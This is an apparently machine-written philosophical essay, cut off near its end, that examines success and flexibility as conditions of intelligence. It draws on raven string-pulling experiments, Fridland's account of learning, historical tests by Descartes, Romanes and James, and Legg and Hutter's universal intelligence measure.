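# Success and Flexibility as Conditions of Intelligence

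## The question and the terms it needs

Intelligence here is a property of behaviour that some ways of acting have and others lack. Many researchers attribute the difference to flexibility, the capacity to keep reaching one's goals as circumstances change. The philosopher Ellen Fridland has argued that success and flexibility together are what intelligence requires. Whether she is right depends on how well this idea fits particular cases, starting with ravens.

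For *An Experimental Investigation of Insight in Common Ravens (Corvus corax)*, the zoologist Bernd Heinrich (1995) hung meat on a string 70 centimetres below a perch. To get the meat, a bird has to reach down, pull up a length of string with its bill, lay it on the perch, step on it, let go with the bill and reach down again. It has to do this at least five times, and if it lets go before stepping on the string, the meat drops back.

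Heinrich's main group was five hand-reared ravens, about eighteen months old, that had never encountered food on a string. Bird 4 pecked and yanked at the string on the first day and gave up. Six hours later it yanked again, put a foot on the string and then pulled up the meat in a sequence of some thirty steps, without a visible mistake. From then on it pulled up meat without hesitating. Bird 5 lived for several days on meat that Bird 4 had pulled up, and on the sixth day did the full sequence itself. Birds 3 and 30 began pulling up meat roughly three and four weeks after the start. Bird 27 never pulled up any. In a separate group of fourteen wild-caught ravens, one bird pulled the food up expertly on his first try.

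Heinrich considered four explanations for how the ravens did it: chance, an inborn programme, learning and insight, by which he meant seeing into the situation before acting. Thirty correct steps in a row are very unlikely to happen by chance. An inborn programme seemed unconvincing because, in twelve years of watching wild ravens at carcasses, he had never seen one pull on one thing to get another. He also saw no trial and error over the steps themselves, which counted against learning. He concluded that insight was the simplest explanation, though he allowed that the first step onto the string might have been an accident that the bird then exploited.

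Later work has left the matter open. Heinrich and Bugnyar, in *Testing problem solving in ravens*, ran the task again with controls for fear of the string, competition from dominant birds and copying, and five of six ravens again produced the sequence suddenly. But *An Investigation into the Cognition Behind Spontaneous String Pulling in New Caledonian Crows* (2010) raises the simpler possibility that seeing the food move closer rewards each pull, so the bird pulls again. *Kea (Nestor notabilis) fail a loose-string connectivity task* (2021) explains how the predictions of the two accounts differ. Faced with two strings of which only one holds food, a bird with insight should choose correctly without trial and error, while a bird that relies on feedback should explore first and then repeat whatever moves the food. The crow experiment could not settle the question, since only two crows succeeded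 in one of its test groups. The feedback account also has trouble explaining why adult greenfinches and canaries fail the standard task, since both species can learn from rewards.

Nobody disputes that Bird 4 got the meat, but there is more than one answer to what would make this intelligent. One answer is that the bird reached its goal and changed what it was doing when yanking failed. This doesn't require settling whether the bird relied on insight or feedback. Another answer is that the bird worked out the solution before carrying it out, in which case whether it acted intelligently depends on how that dispute is settled.

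The choice of definition affects how people treat animals. In *Kinds of Intelligence*, the philosopher of science Marta Halina points out that some scholars infer autonomy from flexible, intentional action, and personhood from autonomy, while United States law still classes a chimpanzee as a thing that people can own. The choice also affects how people regard machines. If intelligence requires only flexible success, people can judge a machine intelligent from its performance, but if it requires a particular kind of thinking, they must first examine how the machine works internally.

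### Intelligence and IQ

The question about Bird 4 is what intelligence is, and it comes before any ranking of who has more. IQ scores don't answer it, because they measure differences between people. A score compares a person with others who took the same test, and test designers set the average at 100 by convention. If everyone alive had exactly the same abilities, there would be no differences to score, but people would still solve problems as intelligently as before. Ravens have no place on the IQ scale, and one could rank them against one another on string-pulling without learning whether string-pulling takes any intelligence.

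### Goal, strategy, representation, transfer

A *goal* is the end state by which we judge whether behaviour has succeeded or failed. For the ravens, it is meat within reach of the bill. Calling this a goal does not imply that the bird pictures the meat in advance or wants it as a person would.

A way of pursuing a goal is a *strategy* if another way of pursuing the same goal could replace it. The ravens had several strategies for getting the meat. Bird 3 at first flew up from the ground and hung from the meat by its bill, tearing off small bits. Bird 5 took meat that Bird 4 had pulled up. When Birds 4 and 5 pulled the string, they drew it sideways along the perch, while Birds 3 and 30 pulled it straight up and piled the loops under their feet.

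A *representation* is an internal state that stands for something and, like a map, can be accurate or inaccurate. Representations are harder to establish than strategies because nobody can observe them directly, but behaviour can provide evidence of them. In a further experiment, Heinrich hung a rock on a second string and crossed the two strings, so that the meat no longer hung below the point where its string met the perch. Bird 4 pulled the meat's string 17 times and the rock's string 4 times, and tugged 9 times at a thread that held the meat to one side. This suggests that the bird had an internal state that tracked which string led to the meat. Birds 3, 5 and 30 never chose the correct string in 79 trials between them. They went for whatever was nearest to the meat, which requires registering where the meat is but not what it hangs from. On uncrossed strings, Birds 4, 5 and 30 had convincingly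 picked out the meat's string, but Bird 3 had not.

*Transfer* is the use of knowledge or skill gained in one situation to succeed in a new one. Heinrich's ravens had only ever found food on pale twine. He then offered them meat on a dark green shoelace beside a rock on the familiar twine, and they went to the shoelace 32 times out of 33. The new situation differed only slightly from the old one, and Heinrich suspected that the contrast in colour made the strings easier to tell apart, but the birds had evidently learned more than a preference for twine. The Go-playing program AlphaGo is a standard example of skill without transfer. It plays far better than any human but, as Halina observes, cannot transfer that skill to chess or even to a non-standard game of Go. She uses "intelligence" for the kind of general ability that does transfer, although she doubts that any precise definition will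 fit every species.

### Necessary and sufficient conditions

Philosophers usually test a definition by asking whether its conditions are necessary and sufficient. A condition is necessary if nothing can qualify without it, and sufficient if anything that meets it qualifies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* uses the traditional definition of a Cockney as someone born within the sound of Bow Bells, the bells of a London church. By that definition, birth in England is necessary for being a Cockney, since the bells can't be heard abroad, but it isn't sufficient, since most of England is out of earshot. Birth on the church steps is sufficient but not necessary, because someone born in the next street would also qualify. Birth within earshot of the bells is both necessary and sufficient, so it can serve as the definition.

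The same test applies to intelligence. Anyone who thinks flexibility is necessary has to explain away every apparent case of rigid but intelligent behaviour. If flexible success is sufficient, then whatever achieves it is intelligent, however simple the mechanism, and a single clear case of flexible success without intelligence would refute the claim.

### What intelligence is, and what shows it

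The remark that intelligence goes with flexible success can mean two things. It can mean that intelligence *consists in* flexible success, or that flexible success is *evidence* of intelligence, which is something else, perhaps a kind of reasoning. A high body temperature illustrates both relations, since it is what a fever consists in and is also evidence of an infection. Ruling out an infection does not show that the patient has no fever.

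The difference matters when we discover how a behaviour works. Suppose that feedback completely explains string-pulling, and that the raven never foresees anything. If flexible success is only evidence of intelligence, this discovery can overturn the judgement that the raven is intelligent. If flexible success is what intelligence consists in, the judgement stands unless the discovery also shows that the behaviour was less flexible than it looked. Heinrich's crossed strings, for example, showed that two of his birds, Birds 5 and 30, could cope with fewer situations than their earlier success had suggested, though the test gave no direct evidence of what the birds were thinking.

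People on both sides can agree about every experiment and still disagree about whether the raven is intelligent. Much of the older writing discusses evidence of intelligence, even where later readers have taken it to define intelligence.

### Three older tests

René Descartes, in part five of the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), asked how one could tell a human being from a machine built to look like one. He proposed two tests. The first was conversation, because he thought no machine could arrange words to answer whatever anyone said to it. The second was action. A machine might do some things as well as people do, or better, but it would fail at others, and those failures would show that it acted from the arrangement of its parts and not from knowledge. Descartes held that reason is a universal instrument, usable on every occasion, while a bodily organ needs a particular arrangement for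 each particular action. He concluded that no machine could in practice contain enough arrangements for all the occasions of life. He also applied the test to animals, and argued that their superiority at certain tasks proves nothing about their minds, since a clock also keeps time better than a person can.

Descartes took breadth of ability as evidence of reason, which he located in an immaterial soul, and gave no weight to success at a single task. His argument's weak point is its premise that every kind of action needs its own fixed arrangement of parts. The argument would not apply to a mechanism that could rearrange itself in response to what happened to it.

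Nineteenth-century writers on evolution wanted to know where in the animal kingdom mind begins. In *Mental Evolution in Animals* (1883), George Romanes treated choice as the sign of mind, but he recognized that reflexes, the automatic responses produced by inherited nervous mechanisms, can also look thoroughly purposeful. His earlier book *Animal Intelligence*, in a passage now available as *Romanes on the Psychological Criteria for Mind*, gives the example of a man with a broken back whose feet jerk away from a tickle he cannot feel. Romanes therefore asked whether the organism can "learn to make new adjustments, or to modify old ones" from its own experience. If it can, inherited mechanisms cannot fully explain its behavior, because heredity could not have prepared for changes made during one animal's life.

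Romanes acknowledged that learning from experience is an imperfect criterion. An animal may have a mind but fail to learn because its memory is poor. Conversely, the nerves of the stomach adjust its movements to experience so much that, if the stomach were an organism, one might think it dimly intelligent. Romanes offered his criterion as the best available basis for inferring consciousness, and did not claim that a mind consists in learning.

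The closest predecessor of the modern idea is in William James (1918), in *The Principles of Psychology*, a textbook first published in 1890. James wrote that iron filings fly to a magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card forever instead of going round it. Romeo, separated from Juliet by a wall, climbs it. A bubble rising through water stays trapped under an upturned jar, but a frog in the same place explores until it finds the rim and gets out. The filings' path is fixed and whether they arrive depends on accident, whereas Romeo keeps the same end and can change his path without limit. James took the pursuit of future ends, with a choice of means, as the "mark and criterion" of mentality.

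Success and flexibility are both recognisable in that formula, and so is a problem they still face. If acid is dropped on the knee of a frog whose brain has been removed, the frog wipes it off with the foot on that side. If that foot is cut off, many frogs move the stump uselessly for a while and then use the other foot. They change the means to a fixed end with only a spinal cord to control the movement. Some physiologists of the time concluded that the spinal cord has a mind. James declined to say whether they had reasoned well, but in his next chapter he conceded that an outside observer who judged only by whether the means were appropriate would find intelligence in reflexes as well as in voluntary acts. So either the spinal cord is intelligent, or changing the means to a fixed end is not enough for intelligence.

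The three tests give different results for Heinrich's ravens. Bird 4 passes James's test because it used its foot when yanking failed, and Romanes's because it kept using the method once it had found it. Birds 3, 5 and 30 did the same on a single string, but then repeated one mistake through 79 trials with crossed strings. Romanes would have been reluctant to count this against them, because he thought a failure to learn could prove little. Descartes would have taken those trials as evidence that the birds lacked reason. But if uneven performance were enough to rule out reason, few people would qualify, since everyone is good at some things and hopeless at others. It seems much more plausible that breadth is a matter of degree than that it separates humans from ravens and clocks.

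## The two-condition account: success and flexibility

James's frog wipes acid off its knee every time, but a response can be that regular without being useful. Some people sneeze whenever they step into bright sunlight, just as everyone blinks when something flies at their eyes, but only the blink has an obvious use. To tell which reaction is useful, one has to know what the person needs and what is going on around them, which a closer study of the muscles would not reveal.

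The philosopher Daniel Dennett took up this problem in *Content and Consciousness* (1969), when behaviourist psychologists hoped to explain behaviour entirely through links between stimuli and responses. Fridland's "Learning Our Way to Intelligence", published in a collection of essays on the book, *Content and Consciousness Revisited* (Muñoz-Suárez and De Brigard, 2015), starts from a passage in which Dennett describes the intelligent storage of information as a capacity to learn from experience so that behaviour "improves in prudence". Dennett's test for it is whether the resulting behaviour suits the system's needs, given the original stimulus and the system's current surroundings. He points out that appropriateness is not a physical or formal property of any event, so nobody can find it by comparing the intrinsic properties of input and output. Making a store of information larger or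 more complex does not automatically produce it either.

Dennett (1974) later contrasted psychology with economics, where it is harmless to assume that people are intelligent. The law of supply and demand holds because people know what they want and charge what the market will bear. Psychologists can't assume intelligence, because they have to explain how creatures that behave so sensibly came to exist. Dennett's 1969 explanation was evolutionary. He applied it to brains as well as to species, arguing that links that served the system's needs survived and others did not.

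That may explain where appropriate links come from, but the blink is also appropriate, and no one considers it intelligent. Fridland finds it hard to tell whether Dennett equated learning with appropriateness or thought one was more basic, but she gives priority to learning.

### Fridland's two conditions

Fridland defines learning as a process in which experience or reasoning changes an agent's behaviour, mental processing or representations in a way that contributes to its goals. The *flexibility condition* is that something changes, and the *success condition* is that the change contributes to the agent's goals. She holds that the two conditions are each necessary and together sufficient for learning, and that learning is the criterion of intelligence.

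Halina presents success and flexibility as conditions on intelligence itself. On her view, an intelligent agent achieves its goals through some change in behaviour, representation or processing. In a footnote, she acknowledges that Fridland framed them as requirements on learning and adds, citing a personal communication from Fridland, that the more direct version is consistent with her account. The two versions can give different results. For example, a young falcon whose dives get closer to the prey but still miss is arguably learning, though it has not yet achieved its goal.

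The change can occur in behaviour, representation or processing. Behaviour is the easiest to observe. Bird 4, for example, stopped yanking the string and began to pull and step. A representation can change without immediately affecting behaviour, as when a driver hears that a bridge has closed but has no reason to cross the river that day. Processing can change while the answer stays the same. A child works out seven plus five by counting on her fingers, and a year later she remembers that it makes twelve. Since a change in any one of the three is enough, researchers who doubt that minds contain representations can still accept the definition.

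The child's arithmetic also explains why Fridland writes of "change" and not of improvement. The child was already getting the right answer, and getting it with less effort still counts as learning. A change that makes the goal harder to reach does not count, even if it comes from experience. The success condition therefore excludes developing post-traumatic stress disorder, which would count as learning under psychologists' common definition, a relatively permanent change in behaviour due to experience. Goals include truth as well as practical results, so on this account nobody can learn that the earth is flat.

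Other writers have proposed longer lists of the marks of intelligence. Fridland considers four: flexibility, transferability, appropriateness and manipulability, which means that the agent, rather than the surroundings, controls the behaviour. She argues that each matters only because it helps to meet one of her two conditions. Transferable and manipulable behaviour is flexible in a particular way, and appropriate behaviour is successful. None of the four is enough alone. A driver who stops in the middle of the road to dance the mambo is not following a rigid routine, but the behaviour is intelligent only if the dance serves some purpose.

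Fridland wants a scientific notion of intelligence, so she doesn't treat every odd consequence as a refutation. For example, she cheerfully accepts the consequence that God is not intelligent, since a being who already knows everything has nothing left to learn.

### If the situation had been different

An agent can do the appropriate thing by luck. Fridland's example is a student who partied before a multiple-choice exam and answers "c" to every question. Some answers are right, but the student would have put "c" whatever the question was. Another student, who studied, also answers "c" to question seven, but would have put "b" if "b" had been right. Only the second student's "c" is intelligent. The first student's overall plan may show a little intelligence, as Fridland allows, but the individual answers show none.

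Fridland states the difference using an idea from the philosopher Fred Dretske's work on knowledge. Someone who glances at a stopped clock just when it happens to be right does not learn the time from it, because the clock would have shown the same time at any other hour. Her version for behaviour is that an agent will not produce a behaviour in a context where it is inappropriate. This is a *counterfactual condition* because it requires that the agent would respond differently if the situation were different in a way that mattered, even if that situation never arises.

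Taken literally, the flexibility condition is too strict, because it leaves no room for mistakes. The student who studied will get some questions wrong, and Bird 4 sometimes pulled the string with the rock on it. It makes more sense to treat the condition as a matter of degree and ask how often an agent drops a response once it stops being appropriate. The success condition is still needed, because a stone never does anything inappropriate and so meets the flexibility condition perfectly.

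Fridland then argues that in the natural world an agent can meet the counterfactual condition only by learning. Besides a worm or no worm, a bird may see half a worm, a worm under water, or a worm in another bird's beak, and one response cannot suit them all. This shows that the bird needs a variety of responses, but not that it needs to learn them, since it might have hatched with a separate response for each kind of case. To show that the bird must learn, Fridland needs something like Descartes's premise that no fixed set of arrangements could cover all the occasions of life. The premise is plausible for a bird in a changing habitat, but much less so for an agent that only ever meets a handful of situations.

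She also considers someone who refuses to call a lucky answer appropriate. On that usage, appropriateness already includes flexibility, so Dennett's criterion is equivalent to hers.

### Five agents and a box

We can put numbers on the two conditions with an invented example, not one of Fridland's. A box has one of four equally likely closures: a hook to lift, a bolt to pull, a cap to twist or a lid to slide. Five agents each get one attempt to open each box.

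- Agent A always twists.
- Agent B lifts, pulls, twists or slides at random.
- Agent C looks at the closure and uses the method that fits it.
- Agent D uses a crowbar, which opens every box.
- Agent E looks at the closure and uses a method that fits a different one. It always pulls hooks, twists bolts, slides caps and lifts lids.

Two quantities are useful besides the success rate. The first is the variety of an agent's methods, defined as their entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability that the agent uses a given method. B uses each of four methods with probability 1/4, so its variety is 4 × ¼ × log₂ 4 = 2 bits, the most information that two yes-or-no answers can carry. A and D each use only one method, so their variety is 0.

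The other quantity is the information that the method carries about the closure. It equals the variety of methods minus the variety that remains once we know the closure: I = H(method) − H(method | closure). Knowing the closure doesn't help us predict B's method, so 2 bits remain and the information is 2 − 2 = 0 bits. For C and E, the closure determines the method, so no variety remains and the information is 2 − 0 = 2 bits.

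| Agent | Success rate | Variety of methods (bits) | Information about the closure (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: always the same method | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| B: random method | 1/4 | 2 | 0 |
| C: method that fits the closure | 4/4 | 2 | 2 |
| D: one method that opens everything | 4/4 | 0 | 0 |
| E: method that fits a different closure | 0/4 | 2 | 2 |

Only C meets both conditions. A is the student who always answers "c", and opens a box only when luck supplies a cap. B varies its behaviour as much as C does, but the variation has nothing to do with the box. D succeeds without changing anything. E is as sensitive to the closure as C is, and puts the sensitivity to no use. (If E picked at random among the three wrong methods, its information would fall to log₂ 4 − log₂ 3, or about 0.4 bits, because its choice would rule out only one closure.)

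Variety is therefore a poor measure of flexibility, even in an agent that always succeeds. Suppose D owned four crowbars of different colours and picked one at random each time. It would open every box and score 2 bits for variety, but its choice of crowbar would not depend on the closure. Fridland's flexibility condition is about changes that help, and the information figure comes closer to measuring that.

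Agent D is a difficult case because it never breaks the counterfactual condition with these four closures. The condition applies only where a behaviour is inappropriate, and the crowbar always works. The difference between D and C appears only when something changes. If a fifth kind of box holds eggs, the crowbar will ruin them, but D will use it anyway if it can do nothing else. Until then, D gets the same results as C with less trouble, and many people would call it the more sensible agent. Fridland could agree if D had tried other methods first and settled on the crowbar because it worked, since she also counts behaviour that an agent has learned in the past.

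However, we cannot tell from C's perfect score how it got its four matches. It may have worked them out, or its maker may have fixed them permanently. In either case its behaviour changes from box to box, which satisfies the flexibility condition as Halina words it. On Fridland's stricter wording, C must have acquired the matches through experience or reasoning, or be able to revise them. We could test whether C can revise them by altering the hooks so that they have to be pushed. If C never stops lifting them, its flexibility is limited to the four original closures.

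### Success relative to a goal

Agent E fails because the goal is to open the box. If the goal were to keep every box shut, E would succeed every time. An agent's success rate can therefore be measured only once its goal is specified.

Which species adapts better can depend on what counts as the goal. Fridland's *Skill learning and conceptual thought* describes an experiment in which Horner and Whiten showed chimpanzees and children how to get a reward out of a locked box, including one movement that did nothing. The chimpanzees left that movement out once they recognised it as useless. The children kept it, although separate experiments established that children could tell useful movements from useless ones. If the goal is simply the reward, the chimpanzees adapted better. But children often also care about how they do something, and a child who wants to open the box the way the adult did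 succeeds at a goal the chimpanzees weren't pursuing.

In his reply to Fridland, at the end of Muñoz-Suárez and De Brigard's collection, Dennett finds nothing substantial to disagree with but stresses that intelligent agents can revise their own interests, so what is in an agent's best interest can change almost without limit. A person may even choose to die for a cause that they rank above their own life. Dennett concludes that no fixed definition will capture intelligence. It seems enough to draw the milder conclusion that the two conditions can stay fixed while the goals we apply them to change. There are also objections to requiring success at all, since an able agent can fail through no fault of its own.

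### The displaced desert ant

Desert ants are a real example of how flexible behaviour can fail. An ant of the genus *Cataglyphis* wanders away from its nest in search of dead insects, and when it finds one it runs back in a nearly straight line, even across ground with no landmarks. It can do this because it keeps track of the directions and distances it has walked. If an experimenter moves the ant from the food to another place, it runs in the direction and roughly the distance that would have taken it home from the food. It ends up on bare ground and begins to search in loops.

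The ant makes a run that would have been appropriate at the food but is not appropriate at the new spot. Like the partying student, the ant fails the counterfactual condition. Fridland's own example of such rigidity is the digger wasp's nesting routine.

Still, the ant's homing is not entirely rigid. Each winding trip out requires a different run home, and the ant makes the right one. In terms of the box example, its direction on the way back carries a good deal of information about the way out. If the ant doesn't find the nest at the end of its run, it starts to search, and the search may well succeed if the experimenter has moved it only a short way. The ant copes with variation in where its own walking has taken it, but not in where somebody else has put it.

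A lack of information, rather than of flexibility, can explain the ant's first few steps in the wrong direction. Its tally depends on its own walking, so it doesn't include the distance the experimenter moved it, and a person carried off blindfolded would also set out the wrong way. But the person would take off the blindfold, see that the surroundings were wrong and stop, whereas an ant on open ground typically runs the whole distance first. Desert ants use familiar landmarks to find their way, so the failure is clearest on bare ground. Both the ant's success and its failure suggest that we should ask which changes an agent can adjust to, and not simply whether it is flexible.

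### How transfer follows

Fridland treats transfer as flexibility across settings rather than within a single one, so it is not a third condition. If someone could add up jellybeans but not matchsticks or sheep, we would doubt that they were really adding. She connects this with the philosopher Gareth Evans's *generality constraint* on thought. Under this constraint, anyone who can think that John is happy and that Harry is friendly must also be able to think that John is friendly, because having a concept means being able to use it in more than one thought.

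In her paper on skill, Fridland suggests that practice does something similar for actions. She uses "ability" for any capacity that reliably achieves practical success, and "skill" for an ability that someone has refined by paying attention to the performance itself. As people refine a skill, they become able to use its elements outside the setting in which they first learned it. But these elements never become as independent of context as concepts, because a person can think of happiness in general but must perform a movement in a particular situation.

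Under the two conditions, an agent needs transfer when it meets something new. It has no ready response, so to reach its goal it must adjust to the situation using what it acquired elsewhere. According to Halina, transfer requires the agent to alter its representations or processing to accommodate the new situation. The success condition applies too, since transferring knowledge is no use if it doesn't help. Fridland remarks that there would be no point in applying what she has learned in yoga to reading a map unless it made her better at reading maps.

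It is less clear how much transfer the two conditions require. AlphaGo responds to positions that no one has played before and wins, so it meets both conditions within standard Go. C meets them for its four boxes. Neither fact implies that the agent could do anything else. Fridland admits that she can't specify exactly how many settings an intelligent state must be able to serve. Halina reserves the word "intelligence" for general ability, but the two conditions don't require this. On their own, they would allow a very narrow agent to be intelligent within its field.

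### How much learning is enough

Many useful changes do not look like intelligence. The philosopher Jesse Prinz, whose objections Fridland discusses, points out that fruit flies can learn to avoid electric shocks, and that one might even say individual neurons learn. Conversely, he objects that some cognitive abilities may be innate rather than learned.

On innate abilities, Fridland replies that either past or future learning is enough. An ability present from birth can count as intelligent if experience can improve it. A skill that has stopped developing can count because it was learned in the past. Her own gymnastics peaked in her second year of high school and has declined since, but the routines she performed at her peak were still the product of learning. Behaviour that experience neither formed nor can change, such as a simple reflex, does not qualify.

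The fruit flies are harder to deal with. Dretske wanted to restrict genuine learning to what happens within an individual's lifetime, because a signal's meaning to that individual helps to explain its behaviour only in that case. Dennett thought the restriction arbitrary. In both evolution and individual learning, a lucky connection occurs and then something favours it, and real learning doesn't begin at any particular number of repetitions.

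Instead of choosing between them, Fridland sorts learning into four levels, which she takes from a classification of creatures that Dennett had proposed and that he admits is deliberately oversimplified:

- *Darwinian* learning takes place through natural selection over many generations, as when lizards evolve camouflage.
- *Skinnerian* learning is conditioning within a lifetime. A child who has often had sugary drinks from red cups comes to prefer red cups.
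- *Popperian* learning is trial and error in the head. A squirrel looks at a bird feeder from several angles before it tries to climb up. The name refers to the philosopher Karl Popper's remark that such creatures can let their hypotheses die in their stead.
- *Gregorian* learning uses language and other tools for thinking, and includes most of what happens in school.

Flexibility increases from level to level, and transfer appears from the Popperian level upwards. If anyone thinks it too generous to count the lower levels as intelligent, Fridland invites them to draw the line higher. In her view, where we prefer to draw it reflects our tastes more than the world.

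People who disagree about which creatures are intelligent can therefore accept the same definition and still disagree about which level of learning intelligence requires. If Darwinian learning is enough, then a lineage of lizards that changes colour over thousands of generations shows some intelligence, and so does the lineage that produced the desert ant's tally. If Popperian learning is required, the ant's homing probably doesn't qualify, and the ravens' string-pulling qualifies only if they worked it out in advance. But the levels make the disagreement more precise, because it is now about how quickly an agent can adjust and whether it has to make its mistakes in the world before it can learn from them.

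### Where the agent ends

The two conditions apply to an agent, and sometimes it isn't obvious what the agent is. Halina describes a 1970s arcade game in which customers played tic-tac-toe against a chicken and seldom won. The chicken had learned to peck a switch for grain whenever a light flashed, and electronic circuitry then chose the move. The chicken did the same thing at every turn, whatever the state of the game, so it was not itself good at tic-tac-toe. But the chicken and the circuitry together responded to each of the customer's moves, and on that narrow task they met both conditions as Halina words them.

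Dennett raises the same issue about people in his reply to Fridland. He says Senator Edward Kennedy was intelligent enough to realise that he couldn't make good decisions on many issues alone, so Kennedy appointed the smartest advisers he could find and listened to them. Dennett thinks that was smart, but he is unsure how far such delegation can go. He compares a bulldozer, which lets its driver move a mountain and remain a weakling, with an exercise machine, which makes its user stronger. A calculator or an adviser can work either way, and people who hand over all the hard questions will have no way of knowing whether the answers are right.

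## Definitions from AI research: success in many environments, or adaptation

Fridland requires both success and flexibility, but researchers who want to build intelligent machines have often defined intelligence mainly by one of the two. Some hold that a machine is intelligent to the degree that it succeeds in many environments, however it manages this. Others hold that intelligence is adaptation, and accept that an intelligent machine may fail. The choice has practical effects because a definition influences the path that research takes, as the computer scientist Pei Wang points out in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019). A team that wants success at chess can write chess knowledge into its program, whereas a team that wants adaptation has to build something that could learn chess.

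### Success across environments

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter set out to define intelligence for any agent, including animals and machines with unfamiliar senses. They began by looking for what psychologists' definitions of human intelligence had in common. Most of these definitions describe an individual who deals with some environment and does well by some standard. Many also stress learning, which suggests that the individual does not know the environment in advance. Legg and Hutter condensed this into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

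To turn the sentence into mathematics, Legg and Hutter let the agent and the environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. They used rewards instead of explaining the goal because they wanted a method that would work for any machine, much as a trainer uses treats to teach a dog that can't be told in words what to do. The agent always tries to collect as much reward as possible, but what earns the reward differs between environments.

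Their first example is a game with two coins. Before the coins settle, the player guesses whether there will be zero, one or two heads, and wins a dollar for a correct guess. With fair coins, the best plan is to guess one every time, which is right half the time. With biased coins, another guess may be better. For instance, if each coin lands heads more than two-thirds of the time, the player should guess two. A good player who doesn't know the bias will keep track of the results and change the guess if another number comes up more often.

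Legg and Hutter represent the agent by its *policy*, a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every history of observations and rewards. "Always guess one" is a policy, and so is "guess one until the record suggests a bias, then switch". A player who follows the second policy learns even though the policy never changes.

How to add up rewards over time is less obvious. Suppose one agent quickly settles on a way to earn 0.9 per turn, while another explores for 80 turns at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1 per turn. After 100 turns the steady agent has about 90 and the explorer has 36. The explorer catches up at turn 640 and is ahead after that. Which agent did better depends on how much early rewards matter. Legg and Hutter let the rewards in each environment determine this, by considering only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. An environment that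 offers 1/2 on the first turn, 1/4 on the second, 1/8 on the third and so on meets this requirement, and an agent that learns slowly there will miss most of the reward.

Finally, the definition must specify how much each environment counts. There are infinitely many, so they cannot all have equal weight. Simple environments get more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. An agent that expects simple patterns should therefore do well on average, even if it is occasionally wrong.

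The resulting measure is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E.

- Υ(π), the Greek letter upsilon, is the universal intelligence of an agent with policy π.
- μ is a single environment, and E is the set of all environments whose odds a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, averaged over everything that might happen by chance.
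- K(μ) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print it, while most random strings have no description much shorter than themselves.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight. Each additional bit of complexity halves it.

An example with three environments shows how the weights work. A specialist gets all the reward in the simplest environment and none in the other two, while a generalist gets a reward of 0.6 in each.

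| Environment | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest | 1/2 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Middle | 1/4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Most complex | 1/8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Weighted total | | 0.5 | 0.525 |

The generalist scores slightly higher overall, although the specialist always does better in its own environment. The generalist would lose if its reward fell below 4/7 (about 0.57), because the simplest environment carries more than half of the total weight. A specialist in the most complex environment would score only 0.125. Legg and Hutter make the same point about Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess at the highest level. Deep Blue could do nothing else, and chess has a tiny weight because it takes many bits to describe, so Deep Blue's universal intelligence is very low.

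The measure also handles luck sensibly. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays out twenty ten-dollar notes, asks "Yes or no?" about each, and gives the player the note if the answer is yes. By the thirteenth note any sensible player says yes, not knowing that the questioner will shoot anyone who says yes to that one. A dim player who has missed the pattern may say no and survive. The sensible player loses in this environment, but the same game without the gun has a shorter description and so counts for more in the measure. The dim player gets one thing right but has no advantage overall, like Fridland's student who answers "c" throughout.

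### When variation pays

Legg and Hutter's formula has no term for change. Varying its behaviour raises an agent's score only in environments where variation brings more reward. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads two fair coins will show. Always guessing one wins half the rounds and guessing at random wins a third, so variation lowers the score. In another example, the environment is very complicated but gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so variation makes no difference.

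They also describe an environment that gives a reward only when the agent's action differs from its previous one. An agent can get every reward by alternating between "up" and "down". It must vary its actions, but it needn't notice anything about its surroundings, so a clockwork toy could succeed.

Responding to its surroundings becomes useful to an agent when it has to cope with several environments and doesn't know which one it is in. In a hypothetical example, two environments have equal weight. One rewards "up" and the other rewards "down", and in both the reward is 1/2 on the first turn, 1/4 on the second and so on. An agent that always chooses "up" gets 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, an average of 0.5. Another agent starts with "up" and switches to "down" if no reward comes. It gets 1 in the first environment and loses only the opening 1/2 in the second, so it averages 0.75.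 No fixed series of actions could do as well, because any action that earns a reward in one environment earns nothing in the other.

Legg and Hutter call flexibility a defining characteristic of intelligence. They remark that Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player if someone changed the rules of chess, while Deep Blue would be useless until its programmers stepped in. But they value flexibility for the reward it brings, so a rigid agent that earned as much across the same environments would get the same intelligence score.

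Their ranking of simple learners follows this pattern. One basic learner keeps a table of which action has worked best after each observation. It usually follows the table but takes a random action one time in ten. It ranks above Deep Blue because it can exploit simple regularities almost anywhere. But it can't master the alternating environment, where there is nothing to observe and the right action depends on what the agent did last. A learner that also takes the last two turns into account can master it, and ranks higher. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, ranks highest. It considers every environment in E that could have produced its history, gives the simpler ones more weight, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward over the whole future.

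### What the formula leaves open

No computer can calculate an agent's universal intelligence, because no computer can calculate K for every environment. Confirming that a program is the shortest requires knowing what all the shorter ones produce, and there is no general way to tell whether a program that is still running will ever stop. AIXI is impossible to build for the same reason. Legg and Hutter reply that they are offering a definition and not a test. Mathematicians likewise define a random sequence as one without any regularity, although nobody can check a sequence for every regularity. One could approximate the measure by generating environments at random and weighting an agent's results by the length of each environment's program.

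The dependence on a *reference machine* seems to me a more serious problem for a measure that is meant to be universal. A program's length depends on the language it is written in, and choosing a reference machine is in effect choosing a language. Changing machines alters K by no more than a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a translator between the two languages. But each bit changes a weight by a factor of two, so only ten bits can change it about a thousandfold.

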